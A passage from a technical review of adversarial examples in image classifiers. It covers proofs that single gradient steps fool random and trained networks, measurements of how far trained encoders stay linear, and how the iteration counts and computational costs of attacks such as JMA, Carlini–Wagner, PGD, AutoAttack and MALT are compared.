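Experiments suggest that much smaller networks behave the same way. For each network size, Bubeck and colleagues drew 100 random networks and tested 100 random input vectors on each, looking for the smallest step along the gradient that reversed the sign. With one hidden layer and more than 50 inputs and 50 neurons, they found such a step every time, and its size hardly depended on m or k. Networks with up to six hidden layers also reached a 100% success rate, although deeper networks seemed to need more inputs and neurons.

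For ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues note that the attacker can also step along a₁w₁ + … + a_kw_k. This direction is the same for every input, so the attacker doesn't need the gradient at the particular input. About half the neurons are active at any given input, which makes the slope in this direction about 0.5, compared with 0.71 along the gradient, so the step has to be about 1.4 times as long.

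### A test based on the change in the gradient

The proofs rest on a short lemma that turns a limit on the gradient's change into a guarantee about the output. Suppose the score f is negative at x, and call the distance to zero the gap, G = −f(x). The attacker aims to raise the score by η and takes the step

s = η∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂²,

where ∇f(x) is the gradient at x. The length of the step is η / ‖∇f(x)‖₂, and with η = G it is the full step. By the lemma, the actual change in the score differs from η by at most

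η · max ‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)‖₂ / ‖∇f(x)‖₂,

where the maximum is over all perturbations δ no longer than s. In words, the relative error of the linear prediction is no larger than the greatest relative change in the gradient.

To prove it, follow the score along the step by writing h(t) = f(x + ts) and letting t run from 0 to 1. The slope of h is

h′(t) = ∇f(x)·s + (∇f(x + ts) − ∇f(x))·s.

The first term equals η. The second is at most the size of the change in the gradient times the length of the step, which equals η times the relative change in the gradient. The total change in the score is the average of h′(t) over the step, so it differs from η by at most the largest difference between h′(t) and η.

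A bound on how much the gradient changes gives a test for one-step success. Suppose the linear approximation predicts that a step will raise the score by η. If the gradient changes by at most a fraction α of its length anywhere in the ball that the step can reach, the score rises by at least (1 − α)η. A step with η = G/(1 − α) is therefore enough to close the gap G, and a slightly longer step crosses the boundary.

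In the earlier example, the score is −2 and the gradient has length 5. If α = 0.2, the full step of length 0.4 might fall short. The attacker instead aims for a rise of 2/0.8 = 2.5, which takes a step of length 0.5. The actual rise must lie between 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 and 1.2 × 2.5 = 3, so the score ends between 0 and 1.

The same condition limits how much longer the attacker's step is than necessary. With α = 0.2, no point in the ball has a gradient longer than 6, so any perturbation that raises the score by 2 must be at least 2/6 = 0.33 long. The attacker's step is therefore at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one that works.

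| α | Length of the step, in full steps | Actual rise, in gaps | Step compared with the shortest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1 to 1.22 | at most 1.22 times as long |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1 to 1.5 | at most 1.5 times as long |
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 1 to 2 | at most 2 times as long |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 to 3 | at most 3 times as long |

The limit on the gradient's change has to hold over the whole lengthened step. On the one-variable curve −2 + t − 0.04t², the slope falls from 1 to 0.8 at t = 2.5, so α = 0.2 passes. The full step of 2 leaves the score at −0.16, and the lengthened step of 2.5 raises it to 0.25. The earlier, more strongly curved example, −2 + t − 0.1t², fails the test for every α, because lengthening the step always changes the slope by more than the test allows. Yet a step slightly longer than 2.76 would still cross the boundary. One step can succeed even when the test fails because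 the test is based on the worst case, in which the largest change in the gradient applies along the whole step.

An attacker who has only one Jacobian cannot check the condition, because it depends on gradients at other points. It is easier to take the step and see whether the decision changes. The condition is useful in proofs, where the limit on α follows from the network's structure.

### Deeper networks and other activation functions

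Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to random ReLU networks with any fixed number of layers. With high probability, one step along the gradient, shorter than the input by a factor of order √m, reverses the sign of the output. The constant in this bound grows exponentially with depth. Layer widths may vary, as long as the narrowest layer is wider than a certain power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width.

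Their proof splits the change in the gradient into one contribution per layer. To bound a layer's contribution, the researchers have to consider every perturbation in a ball around the input. The narrowest earlier layer determines how many dimensions that ball still occupies, so narrow layers affect the size of the error. The conditions are again far from practical, because the proof raises the logarithm to a power of 240 times the number of hidden layers. If the unspecified constant is 1, even a network with one hidden layer would need more than 10²⁰⁰ inputs.

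Some limit on depth is necessary. Bartlett and colleagues also showed that a random ReLU network with at least m³ sufficiently wide layers gives almost the same output for all inputs of equal length. Each random layer brings the directions of any two inputs closer together. After enough layers, the output has the same sign everywhere, so there are no adversarial examples. For m = 150,528, however, m³ is over 10¹⁵.

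Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width for both two-layer and deeper random networks of fixed depth. Their activation function need only be continuous, not constant, and differentiable almost everywhere, with a slope that is continuous almost everywhere and grows no faster than a polynomial. Earlier proofs showed that the network is nearly linear throughout a ball, but a one-step attack moves only along the gradient, so Montanari and Wu show near-linearity only in that direction. The gradient depends on the same random weights as the network's output, which complicates the proof. They handle this by fixing the few combinations of weights that determine the gradient and treating the rest as fresh random numbers.

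Montanari and Wu also discuss deep networks adjusted so that both signs are common. Such a network must have adversarial examples, but its function becomes rougher as depth increases, so they expect these examples to be harder to find with a single step.

Adversarial examples can exist for reasons unrelated to linearity. If two classes each occupy a substantial share of a high-dimensional sphere, almost every point on the sphere lies close to the border between them. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) uses a related argument about rotations to prove that nearby adversarial examples exist for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. The proof gives no method for finding these examples.

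In February 2026, Daniely and Mehalel proved that one gradient step reverses the decision of a random convolutional network with probability at least 0.95. With inputs between −1 and 1, the length of the step does not grow with the size of the image. Their network has a fixed number of layers, a smooth activation function, and a width that doesn't increase too much from one layer to the next. They exclude ReLU but conjecture that a similar proof would cover it.

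Their proof uses the gradient test with α = 1/3. If the output's size is at most a, a step meant to change it by 2a changes it by at least 4a/3, so even an output of a ends at −a/3 or below. A step meant to change it by 1.5a would have been just enough to reach zero.

### Networks after training

Random networks classify images no better than chance, so these theorems matter for real attacks only if trained networks are also nearly linear. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, proved that they are when training hardly changes the weights. In this "lazy" regime, each neuron's weights stay within a distance of order 1/√k of their starting values. Very wide networks can learn this way because small changes to many neurons add up.

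For two-layer ReLU networks, Wang and colleagues showed that one gradient step reverses the decision at a given input. With high probability over the starting weights, this holds at once for every network in the lazy region, where weights stay close to their starting values, however the network was trained. Training on adversarial examples would not help unless it moved the weights out of this region. Apart from constants, the width must lie between m^2.4 and exp(m^0.24), where m is the number of inputs. For digits with 784 pixels, the lower limit is about 9 million neurons. In many practical networks, the weights move much further from their starting values, and in the researchers' experiments, networks became more robust when their weights could move further.

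Another theorem allows the weights to change a lot but restricts the data. Suppose a pixel is black, with value 0, in every training image. The update to a neuron's weights is a weighted sum of training images, so the weight on that pixel keeps its random starting value throughout training. An attacker who brightens the pixel therefore makes the network respond to random weights.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) study the general form of this situation in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. The training images lie in a linear subspace P, which leaves q directions at right angles to all of them. Training changes only the part of each weight vector inside P. The researchers prove that the gradient has a large component outside P, of order √(q/m) if a fixed share of the neurons is active. They also prove that small adversarial perturbations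 exist outside P if q is also much larger than the number of neurons. With 100 neurons and m = 150,528, this second condition requires q to be at least about 67,000.

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir used this setting to prove near-linearity for a trained network. Their two-layer network starts from random weights, and gradient descent changes only the first layer. The activation function has a slope of at least β > 0 everywhere, and its slope changes at a rate of at most L. With probability at least 1 − γ, a perturbation of length R outside P changes the outside part of the gradient by at most

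20LR(√(log(k/γ)/q) + log(1/γ)/k).

They compare this with a lower bound of about β on the length of that part of the gradient. The bound should include an extra factor of √(q/m), because only q of the m random components of each weight vector lie outside P. This correction doesn't change their conclusion, because they assume that q is a fixed share of m. If the number of neurons is also at least a fixed share of q, and R is much smaller than √q, the change shrinks toward zero relative to the gradient as m grows.

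The guarantee is weak for actual image sizes. With L = R = 1, k = q = 100,000 and γ = 0.01, the bound on the change is 0.25. For an ImageNet-sized input and β = 0.5, the corrected lower limit on the gradient is about 0.41, so α could be as high as 0.6.

The theorem also assumes that the activation function has a positive minimum slope. This rules out ReLU, which is flat for negative inputs, but allows a smoothed "leaky" version that keeps a small slope there. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir make this assumption because training could otherwise leave every neuron on a flat part of its curve at some input. The theorem covers only perturbations outside P, whereas an ordinary gradient step usually also has a part inside P.

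Real images lie only roughly in a small subspace. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi report that 216 of the 3,072 possible directions in CIFAR-10 account for 95% of the variance. The remaining 5% still lets training change the weights in the other directions. The same researchers found that starting from smaller random weights or penalizing large weights during training reduces the vulnerability outside P. Both methods shrink the random weights that training on the data would leave untouched.

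### Cases without a theorem

None of these results covers a deep network after ordinary training. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether such networks stay nearly linear during training, so that has to be measured.

The theorems also concern a single output, while an attack on a multi-label network may have to control twenty. Bartlett and colleagues give a version of the lemma's bound that holds for a step in any direction, so it can be applied to each output separately. Suppose every output has a gradient of length 5, the step has length 0.5 and α is 0.2. Each output can differ from its linear prediction by up to 0.2 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.5. To guarantee success, the attacker would need a margin of 0.5 on all twenty outputs. Adding these margins lengthens the step, which allows larger errors.

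Moving several outputs at once may also take a much longer step in a trained network than in a random one. In a random network with independent outputs, the gradients would be nearly at right angles, so moving 20 outputs by about 1 each would take a step only about √20, or 4.5, times as long as moving one. In a trained network, related labels may have nearly parallel gradients, which can require a step long enough that it may leave the range where the network is close to linear.

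Bubeck and colleagues point out that training on one-step adversarial examples can protect a network against one-step attacks while leaving it vulnerable to multi-step attacks. The theorems on random weights do not explain how training produces this difference.

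## How far does the linear prediction hold in trained networks?

Anyone with access to a trained network can test the linear prediction by computing Jδ for a perturbation δ, running the network on x and x + δ, and comparing the predicted change with the actual one. Published results vary widely. In some tests, the prediction error exceeds the tolerance at a twentieth of a gray level, while in others the prediction stays close to the actual logits all the way to an adversarial example. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the researchers measured.

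### The departure scale

The most detailed measurements come from Szymkowiak and colleagues, who studied image encoders, the parts of networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. In the classifiers they tested, a final linear layer turns the embedding into logits, so any curvature in the logits comes from the encoder.

Write E(x) for the embedding and J for its Jacobian. For perturbations δ of a fixed length in a chosen set of directions, the researchers compare the real change, E(x + δ) − E(x), with Jδ in two ways:

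size ratio = average of ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖² / average of ‖Jδ‖²

mean cosine = average cosine of the angle between E(x + δ) − E(x) and Jδ

The size ratio and the mean cosine both equal 1 if the prediction is exact. The embedding moves further than the Jacobian predicts if the size ratio is above 1, and in a different direction if the mean cosine is below 1.

The departure scale is the smallest perturbation size at which either the size ratio or the mean cosine leaves a set tolerance. At a tolerance of 10%, the size ratio must stay between 0.9 and 1.11, and the mean cosine must stay above 0.9. The size ratio compares squared lengths, so its range allows an error of only about 5% in length. The cosine condition is looser, since a cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees. An embedding that moves the predicted distance, but 26 degrees away from the predicted direction, misses its predicted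 position by 45% of that distance.

A step can be much longer than the departure scale and still change the decision. On the steepening curve from the earlier one-variable example, −2 + t + 0.25t², the departure scale is 0.22. The full step of 2 is nine times as long and still changes the decision. The same step fails on the flattening curve, −2 + t − 0.1t², although it is only four times the departure scale of 0.51.

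### Seven trained encoders

The main experiment covered seven trained encoders and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class. Three encoders were trained on labeled images, two on images alone and two on images with captions. For each photograph, Szymkowiak and colleagues drew 2,048 random directions, in opposite pairs, and tested 17 perturbation sizes from 0.0066 to 66 gray levels. They also tested the Jacobian's leading singular direction, where a perturbation of a given length has the largest predicted effect. The table gives the median departure scales in gray levels.

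| Encoder | Learned from | Random directions, 10% tolerance | Random directions, 50% tolerance | Most sensitive direction, 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | labels | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.007 or less |
| ConvNeXt-T | labels | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.027 |
| ViT-S/16 | labels | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.007 or less |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 0.31 | 1.23 | 0.035 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-T | images alone | 0.15 | 0.74 | about 0.013 |
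| CLIP | captions | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.007 or less |
| SigLIP 2 | captions | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.007 or less |

The rounding in ordinary image files introduces a root-mean-square error of about 0.29 gray levels, which is more than the median departure scale along random directions for every encoder except DINOv2. Smoother perturbations did not increase this distance much. When the researchers restricted the random directions to coarse or fine patterns, the median for the three label-trained encoders stayed between 0.07 and 0.40 gray levels.

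The most sensitive direction matters more to an attacker. The Jacobian predicts that a step in this direction moves the embedding 130 to 220 times as far as a random step of the same length. The gradient of any logit is a weighted sum of the singular directions, and the weights tend to be larger for the sensitive ones. So an attack usually moves in directions where the linear prediction becomes inaccurate after a short step.

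Beyond the departure scale, the error depends on the direction. Along random directions, the embedding first moves further than predicted. The median size ratio peaks at values from 1.3 for ResNet-50 to 8.0 for CLIP, at perturbations of 0.66 to 3.7 gray levels, and then falls below 1. Along the most sensitive direction, the embedding moves less than predicted from the start. At 1.17 gray levels, the squared change is at most 3.2% of the prediction for any encoder, so the embedding moves less than a fifth as far as the Jacobian predicts.

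To explain the rise and fall along random directions, Szymkowiak and colleagues tracked the embedding as the image moves in a straight line. The Jacobian at each point gives the embedding's velocity, and adding up these velocities gives the total change. In the four encoders they examined, the embedding speeds up at first, which pushes the size ratio above 1. But its path also keeps turning. Beyond about 1 to 2.7 gray levels, its direction of movement is almost unrelated to the starting direction, and later movements partly cancel earlier ones.

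### Before and after training

The theorems on random networks concern a step of length about 1 from an input of length √m. For an ImageNet photograph with a root-mean-square pixel value of half the full range, this corresponds to about a third of a gray level. Two untrained encoders stayed linear well past that distance. At a 10% tolerance along random directions, the median departure scale was 13.2 gray levels for ConvNeXt-T and 6.9 for ViT-S/16. It was only 0.26 for an untrained ResNet-50, and after training it was between 0.12 and 0.16 for all three networks.

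Most of the loss of linearity can happen early in training. Szymkowiak and colleagues followed one ConvNeXt-T through 128 passes over the ImageNet training set. Its median departure scale was 16.2 gray levels a third of the way through the first pass, 1.4 at the end of that pass, and 0.17 at the end of training. Bartlett and colleagues had left open whether deep networks stay nearly linear during training. This result suggests that ordinary training destroys much of a network's initial linearity, but it doesn't settle the question, because the departure scale is not the condition in their proofs.

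The departure scale depends less on depth after training than before. In a family of CIFAR-10 networks with 8 to 218 layers, it fell in inverse proportion to depth at initialization but was nearly the same at every depth after training. Two CIFAR-10 networks that had memorized randomly shuffled labels had departure scales 2.5 and 3.2 times as long as those of the same designs trained on the true labels, so fitting a training set perfectly does not by itself make the linear range as short as it is in networks trained on the true labels.

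Adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples, can make a network far less sensitive without extending its linear range. As the Euclidean training budget for ResNet-50 networks rose from 0.03 to 5, the average squared change that the Jacobian predicts fell by a factor of about 1,700, or about 41 in length, while the median departure scale stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 gray levels. Training with a maximum-norm budget of 4 gray levels lengthened the range from 0.23 to 0.38 for ResNet-50 and from 0.23 to 0.77 for ViT-S/16, but a budget of 8 shortened it to 0.09 for ResNet-50.

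How easily a one-shot attack succeeds depends on the length of the full step relative to the linear range in the same direction. A longer linear range does not necessarily make the attack easier, because the full step also gets longer if the gradient shrinks by a larger factor than the score gap.

### DeepFool's first step

Szymkowiak and colleagues made this comparison for DeepFool on four ImageNet classifiers. DeepFool's first step is an untargeted full step with a 2% overshoot, so it would always change the label if the linear prediction were exact. It changed the label for 8.5% to 39.4% of the images, depending on the classifier.

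Many of the failed steps came close to changing the decision. The median change in the score difference was 66% to 94% of the predicted amount, leaving 4% to 33% of the original gap. The median step was only 0.06 to 0.13 gray levels long, but the median departure scale along these steps was at most 0.04.

In 77% to 90% of the images, the first step was longer than the departure scale. It changed the label in only 0.2% to 6.0% of these cases for three of the classifiers, and in 25.5% for ConvNeXt-T. When the step was within the departure scale, it changed the label in 57% to 90% of cases. Some failures are expected even then, because a tolerance of 10% lets the embedding move about 5% less far than predicted, and the overshoot makes up for only 2%.

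The comparison also predicts how many iterations DeepFool needs. The median was one when the first step was within the departure scale, two when it was up to three times as long, and three or four when it was more than ten times as long. The split was even clearer on adversarially trained networks, where steps longer than the departure scale almost never changed the label and steps well within it almost always did.

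These results are for the easiest kind of attack, which can cross whichever decision boundary is nearest. A targeted attack on a network with many labels usually has to move the input further and control more outputs, so its first step probably leaves the linear range more often.

The linear prediction also overestimated the change in a test of ODIN, a method for detecting images unlike those in the training set. ODIN first changes every pixel value by 0.357 gray levels in the direction given by the sign of a gradient, much as FGSM does. It uses the gradient of the logarithm of the network's highest class probability, computed after heavily smoothing the probabilities. The linear prediction gave the correct sign of the change in this logarithm for at least 97.8% of the images, but the median change was only 31% to 64% of the predicted size. At about a third of a gray level, a step computed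 from the gradient would therefore have been too short.

### Robust classifiers

Melamed and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, the paper with the theorem on perturbations outside the data's subspace. They tested two classifiers built to resist attacks, one for ImageNet and one for CIFAR-100. They mainly measured the change in the gradient divided by the gradient's length at the original image, the same ratio as α in the earlier test for one-step success. They computed it at 100 evenly spaced points along a random direction and along the gradient.

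Along random directions, the change was very small, although every pixel value moved by up to 4 gray levels on ImageNet and 8 on CIFAR-100. Along the gradient, the change was small from one point to the next but added up to a larger total, even though the perturbation was shorter. It was shorter because the researchers scaled it so that only the most strongly altered pixel value reached the limit.

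Melamed and colleagues also found that the average change along the gradient was almost the same for ImageNet and CIFAR-100, although an ImageNet input has 49 times as many values. They take this as a sign of near-linearity, since the change did not grow with input size. This is weaker than the theoretical result for the random two-layer networks of Bubeck and colleagues, where a 49-fold increase in input size would shrink the bound on this ratio about sevenfold. However, two classifiers with different designs are too few to establish a trend.

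Melamed and colleagues plotted the logits along the path from each of several images to its adversarial example, next to the straight lines that the Jacobian predicts. The two look much alike. The curves were less straight for an image on which AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, had failed. They suspect that networks are less linear around images that are hard to attack. If so, plots that end at a successful adversarial example make networks look more linear than they are on average.

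Their attack, MALT, also provides indirect evidence. It uses the linear approximation only to choose target classes, ranking them by DeepFool's estimate of the distance to each boundary. It then runs an iterative attack against the nine nearest. On nine robust classifiers, MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did and usually a few more, and on ImageNet it took about a fifth of the time. However, ranking the classes correctly requires a less accurate approximation than crossing a boundary in one step.

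### Counting linear pieces

A ReLU network is exactly linear until a neuron switches on or off, so its input space divides into pieces, each with a constant Jacobian. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) introduced an algorithm that finds every piece along a line between two images. The algorithm follows the line through the network one layer at a time and records each point where the input to a ReLU changes sign.

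Tests showed that an image and its FGSM adversarial example did not lie in the same linear piece, and the line between them crossed many pieces. In one set of tests on normally trained networks, the FGSM line had a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as a random line from the same image. For networks trained with a robust method called DiffAI, the ratio was 0.98. Robust training also reduced the number of pieces along a line by up to a factor of five.

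Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded from their count of linear pieces that they had falsified the assumption behind the linear explanation of adversarial examples, but the number of pieces is a poor guide to the size of the error. If we approximated the curve −2 + t − 0.04t² with a thousand short line segments, the attacker's lengthened step of 2.5 would still work. No step would work on a function with only two pieces that rises with slope 1 from −2 until t = 1 and then stays flat, because it never reaches zero.

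Because the gradient only has to stay roughly constant, the researchers also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients in the later pieces. The average relative error was over 250%. This is much stronger evidence against near-linearity than the count, although a few images with very small starting gradients can dominate such an average. FGSM had still changed the decision on the images they tested.

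Neighboring pieces can also have similar gradients. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, examined small handwritten-digit classifiers with 3,072 ReLUs. From each of 1,000 test images, they moved up to about 0.9 gray levels in 100 random directions and compared the gradients in the pieces they reached with the gradient at the image. The gradients pointed in similar directions. However, the random moves were at right angles to the gradients of all the logits, so an attacker would avoid them, and the comparison ignores changes in the gradient's length.

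The linear pieces vary greatly with training details. In one of Zhang and Wu's networks, the piece around a test image contained points from an average of 8.8 of the ten classes. When the same design was trained with a learning rate ten times higher, the average was 1.1. An adversarial example can therefore lie in the same exactly linear piece as the original image, though it is often far from that image.

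### Images close to a boundary

In an earlier study, *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) tested the predicted distance to the decision boundary, the quantity that matters most to a one-shot attacker. They moved images along the gradient of the loss and predicted where the label would change, much as DeepFool does. For each rival class, they divided the logit gap by the rate at which it should close along this direction, calculated from the Jacobian, and took the smallest result.

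Across a full test set of handwritten digits, the linear prediction closely matched the true distance to the boundary when that distance was small. The predictions scattered more widely for images further away.

This pattern probably explains some of the success of single steps. Images closest to a decision boundary need the shortest steps, and the linear prediction is most accurate over short distances. Such images are common. Cubuk and colleagues found that FGSM with a budget of only 0.2 gray levels lowered the accuracy of every ImageNet network they studied by 10 to 25 percentage points. Below this budget, the loss of accuracy grew roughly in proportion to the budget. A linear model predicts this proportional growth if small gaps between the top two logits are about equally common at every size, and they observed roughly this distribution in many networks.

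### Why the measurements disagree

Some of the differences come from comparing outputs instead of changes in outputs. *Neural Expansion* (2026) seems to contradict Szymkowiak and colleagues by finding that training lengthens the linear range. In a small network for handwritten digits, the linear approximation stayed accurate up to a distance of 0.2 to 0.4 before training. After training, the range was 0.4 in the most sensitive directions and 1.2 in the least sensitive. But the approximation counted as accurate if the cosine between the network's whole output, f(x + δ), and its approximation, f(x) + Jδ, stayed above 0.95. Suppose f(x) is (10, 0), the Jacobian predicts a change of (0, 1), and the output does not change at all. The predicted change is completely wrong, but the cosine is 0.995. The cosine stays high for perturbations that hardly affect the output, whether or not the network is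 linear.

In robust networks, Melamed and colleagues found almost no change in the gradient several gray levels away in random directions, while Szymkowiak and colleagues found that robust encoders depart from their linear prediction within one gray level. Both can be true because the linear prediction along a random direction is so small. For an ImageNet-sized input, a random step typically changes a linear score only 1/388 as much as a gradient step of the same length. If the gradient changes by 1% of its length, the prediction for a gradient step is off by at most 1%. For a random step, the error can be almost four times the predicted change if the gradient changes in the direction of the step.

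An embedding can also leave its predicted path without affecting the decision. ResNet-50's embedding has 2,048 numbers, and the boundary between two classes depends on a single weighted sum of them. Errors that leave this sum unchanged shorten the departure scale but don't affect the attack. This helps the attacker a lot with one-hot encoding and a nearby second class. It helps less as the attacker has to control more outputs, because each output adds another weighted sum that has to be correct.

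Finally, the studies tolerate different amounts of error in the prediction. Raising the tolerance from 10% to 50% lengthens ResNet-50's median departure scale from 0.15 to 0.82 gray levels. How much error an attacker can tolerate depends on how far past the predicted boundary they are willing to go. With DeepFool's 2% overshoot, the score has to change by at least 98% of the predicted amount. If it changes by only 66%, the lowest of the four medians, the attacker needs a step about 1.5 times as long as the full step, or longer if the score continues to flatten.

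## How are an attack's iterations counted?

When the first step doesn't change the network's decision, the attacker has to do more work, which papers usually report as a number of iterations. But one iteration can mean computing a whole Jacobian, following one gradient, or just checking the label of one image.

### JMA's count

JMA tries a full step, and if it misses, makes a short move instead and computes a new Jacobian. Once a full step succeeds, a binary search looks for a shorter perturbation that still works. Tondi and colleagues add the two kinds of work together:

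reported iterations = (v − 1) + 6,

where v is the number of passes through the attack's main loop and 6 is the number of steps in the binary search. Each pass through the loop computes one Jacobian and tries one full step. Every pass except the last ends in a miss and a short move, so v − 1 is the number of updates. If the first full step works, v is 1 and the reported count is 6. A count of 7 means one update and two Jacobians, and in general the number of Jacobians is the reported count minus 5.

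The binary search runs along the last full step. It tests the midpoint, keeps the half in which the decision changes, and repeats. Six halvings locate the crossing to within 1/64 of the step, or about 1.6%. On the steepening curve from the one-variable example, −2 + t + 0.25t², the full step ends at 2 and the true crossing is at 1.464. The search tests 1, 1.5, 1.25, 1.375, 1.4375 and 1.46875. The last one succeeds, so the attack returns a step of about 1.469. The search cannot change whether the attack succeeds, because it starts from an image that already has the target decision.

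Croce and Hein end their attack with a similar search that takes only three steps. Each step tests the point where a straight line between the scores at the two ends would cross zero, rather than the midpoint. On the same curve, the tested points are 1.333, 1.455 and 1.463. They approach the crossing quickly, but all three fall short of it, so the shortest step known to work is still 2. On a flattening curve, the tested points would land just past the crossing and succeed.

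### What one iteration costs

A forward pass runs the network on an image and gives its outputs. A backward pass computes the gradient of a single number, such as one logit or the loss, with respect to every pixel. FGSM uses only the gradient of the loss, so it needs one forward and one backward pass. JMA needs the gradient of every output, so computing the Jacobian of a network with n outputs takes about n backward passes. Each step of the binary search only checks the decision, so it takes one forward pass.

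These figures give a rough total for JMA. Each round of the main loop takes a forward pass for the logits, n backward passes for the Jacobian and another forward pass to check the result. With v rounds and the six search steps, the total is v(n + 2) + 6 passes. A one-shot success therefore takes 28 passes on a network with 20 labels and 2,008 on a network with 2,000 classes, although the reported count is 6 for both. JMA also has to solve a non-negative least-squares problem for each Jacobian, which takes time but no passes through the network.

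Tondi and colleagues tested JMA on a network with 2,000 classes from the ImageNet collection. With the largest step size they tried, the attack succeeded on every image and averaged 12.11 iterations and 160 seconds per image. Subtracting 5 from the iteration count gives an average of 7.11 Jacobians, at about 22.5 seconds each, or roughly 14,000 backward passes per image. On a network of the same type with 20 labels, JMA averaged 8.48 iterations and 0.69 seconds, or about 0.2 seconds per Jacobian. With 100 times as many outputs, each Jacobian and its least-squares problem took about 110 times as long. Tondi and colleagues attribute the longer time to the least-squares problem, but the number of backward passes also grows in proportion to the number of outputs, and the reported times do not separate the two.

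An attack can even use fewer iterations and take much longer. On the same 20-label network, Tondi and colleagues ran MLA-LP, a multi-label attack that uses linear programming to find each perturbation. It averaged 5.79 iterations, fewer than JMA, but took 788 seconds, over 1,100 times as long.

Iterations are easier to compare among attacks that follow one gradient at a time. The most common of these is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated steps along the loss gradient and projects the perturbation back to the allowed size whenever it gets too large. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (Hou, Gao and Liu, 2025) estimates that the usual 20 to 100 steps take about 40 to 200 times as much computation as classifying the image once, because each step requires a forward and a backward pass.

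Two PGD attacks with the same number of steps can differ in computation by about a factor of three. Hou and colleagues found that the values inside a network change little between steps after the first few. Their version of PGD recomputes a layer only where its input has changed by more than a set threshold and otherwise reuses the earlier result. Adversarial training with this version gave comparable results with 30% of the original computation.

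### Binary search over a loss weight

The Carlini–Wagner attack also uses a binary search, but over the weight on a penalty term, much as Szegedy and colleagues did, so each search step contains a whole optimization. The penalty is positive as long as the target class's logit is lower than the largest of the other logits. If the weight is too small, the perturbation stays too short to change the image's label, and if it is too large, the perturbation becomes longer than necessary.

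A good guess rarely removes the need for this search. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) ran the attack on handwritten digits and found that the best weight ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. The best weight also tended to be higher for networks trained on adversarial examples.

For the Carlini–Wagner attack, Tondi and colleagues count only the updates made with the final weight. If the search tries ten weights, this leaves out nine of the ten optimizations. They acknowledge this and say that running time better reflects how much computation the attack needs.

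The difference is large in one of the tests on photographs with 20 possible labels, where JMA and a multi-label version of the Carlini–Wagner attack both reached the target on every image.

| | JMA | Carlini–Wagner | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported iterations | 7.51 | 181 | 24 |
| Running time | 7.3 seconds | 470 seconds | 64 |
| Estimated passes | 61 | 3,600 | 59 |

The last row is an estimate. JMA's count corresponds to 2.51 Jacobians, or 61 passes by the formula above. For the other attack, the estimate assumes 181 updates for each of ten weights, at two passes per update. Tondi and colleagues don't report the updates for the other nine weights, so the estimate's close agreement with the running times is partly luck. Still, the omitted optimizations probably explain most of the gap between the ratios of 24 and 64.

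Rony and colleagues designed an attack that needs no weight. After each gradient step, it shortens the perturbation by a fixed percentage if the image is adversarial and lengthens it if not. Each iteration uses one gradient, and the attack never restarts. Untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs took less than 10 minutes, compared with over 35 hours for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

Running time is an imperfect measure too, because it depends on the hardware and the quality of the code. It can also vary for no obvious reason. Tondi and colleagues attacked two ECOC networks with the same basic design and number of outputs, one for CIFAR-10 and one for handwritten digits. With the same step size, JMA took about 1.1 seconds per Jacobian on the CIFAR-10 network and 6.5 on the digit network.

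### Counting passes

Counting forward and backward passes gives a measure that doesn't depend on hardware. Melamed and colleagues did this for their attack, MALT, and for AutoAttack. MALT first ranks 100 candidate target classes, using one backward pass for each. It then runs nine targeted attacks, each with 100 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. These attacks add 900 forward and 900 backward passes, bringing the total to 1,900.

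AutoAttack consists of four attacks:

| Part of AutoAttack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| APGD without a target | 100 | 100 |
| APGD against nine target classes | 900 | 900 |
| Croce and Hein's attack against nine target classes | 1,827 | 900 |
| Square Attack, a random search without gradients | 5,000 | 0 |
| Total | 7,827 | 1,900 |

AutoAttack's total is 9,727 passes, about five times as many as MALT's, which is consistent with the difference in their running times on ImageNet. Melamed and colleagues treat a forward and a backward pass as taking the same time. If a backward pass took twice as long, the ratio would fall from 5.1 to 4.0, because AutoAttack uses mostly forward passes.

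Both totals are for an attack that runs to the end. MALT stops as soon as it finds an adversarial example, so an easy image may need only a few hundred passes. In Scionis and colleagues' tests with Euclidean budgets, AutoAttack used at most 7,566 passes, probably because it also skips its later attacks once an earlier one succeeds on an image.

A pass count can still be too low if a Jacobian is counted as one backward pass. Croce and Hein count two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration of their attack. This is right when the attacker has chosen a target, as in AutoAttack, because the attack then needs only the gradient of the difference between two logits. Without a target, the attack compares the distances to all other classes' boundaries, which requires the gradient of every logit. On a network with 1,000 classes, this takes about 1,000 backward passes per iteration.

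### Common budgets in benchmarks

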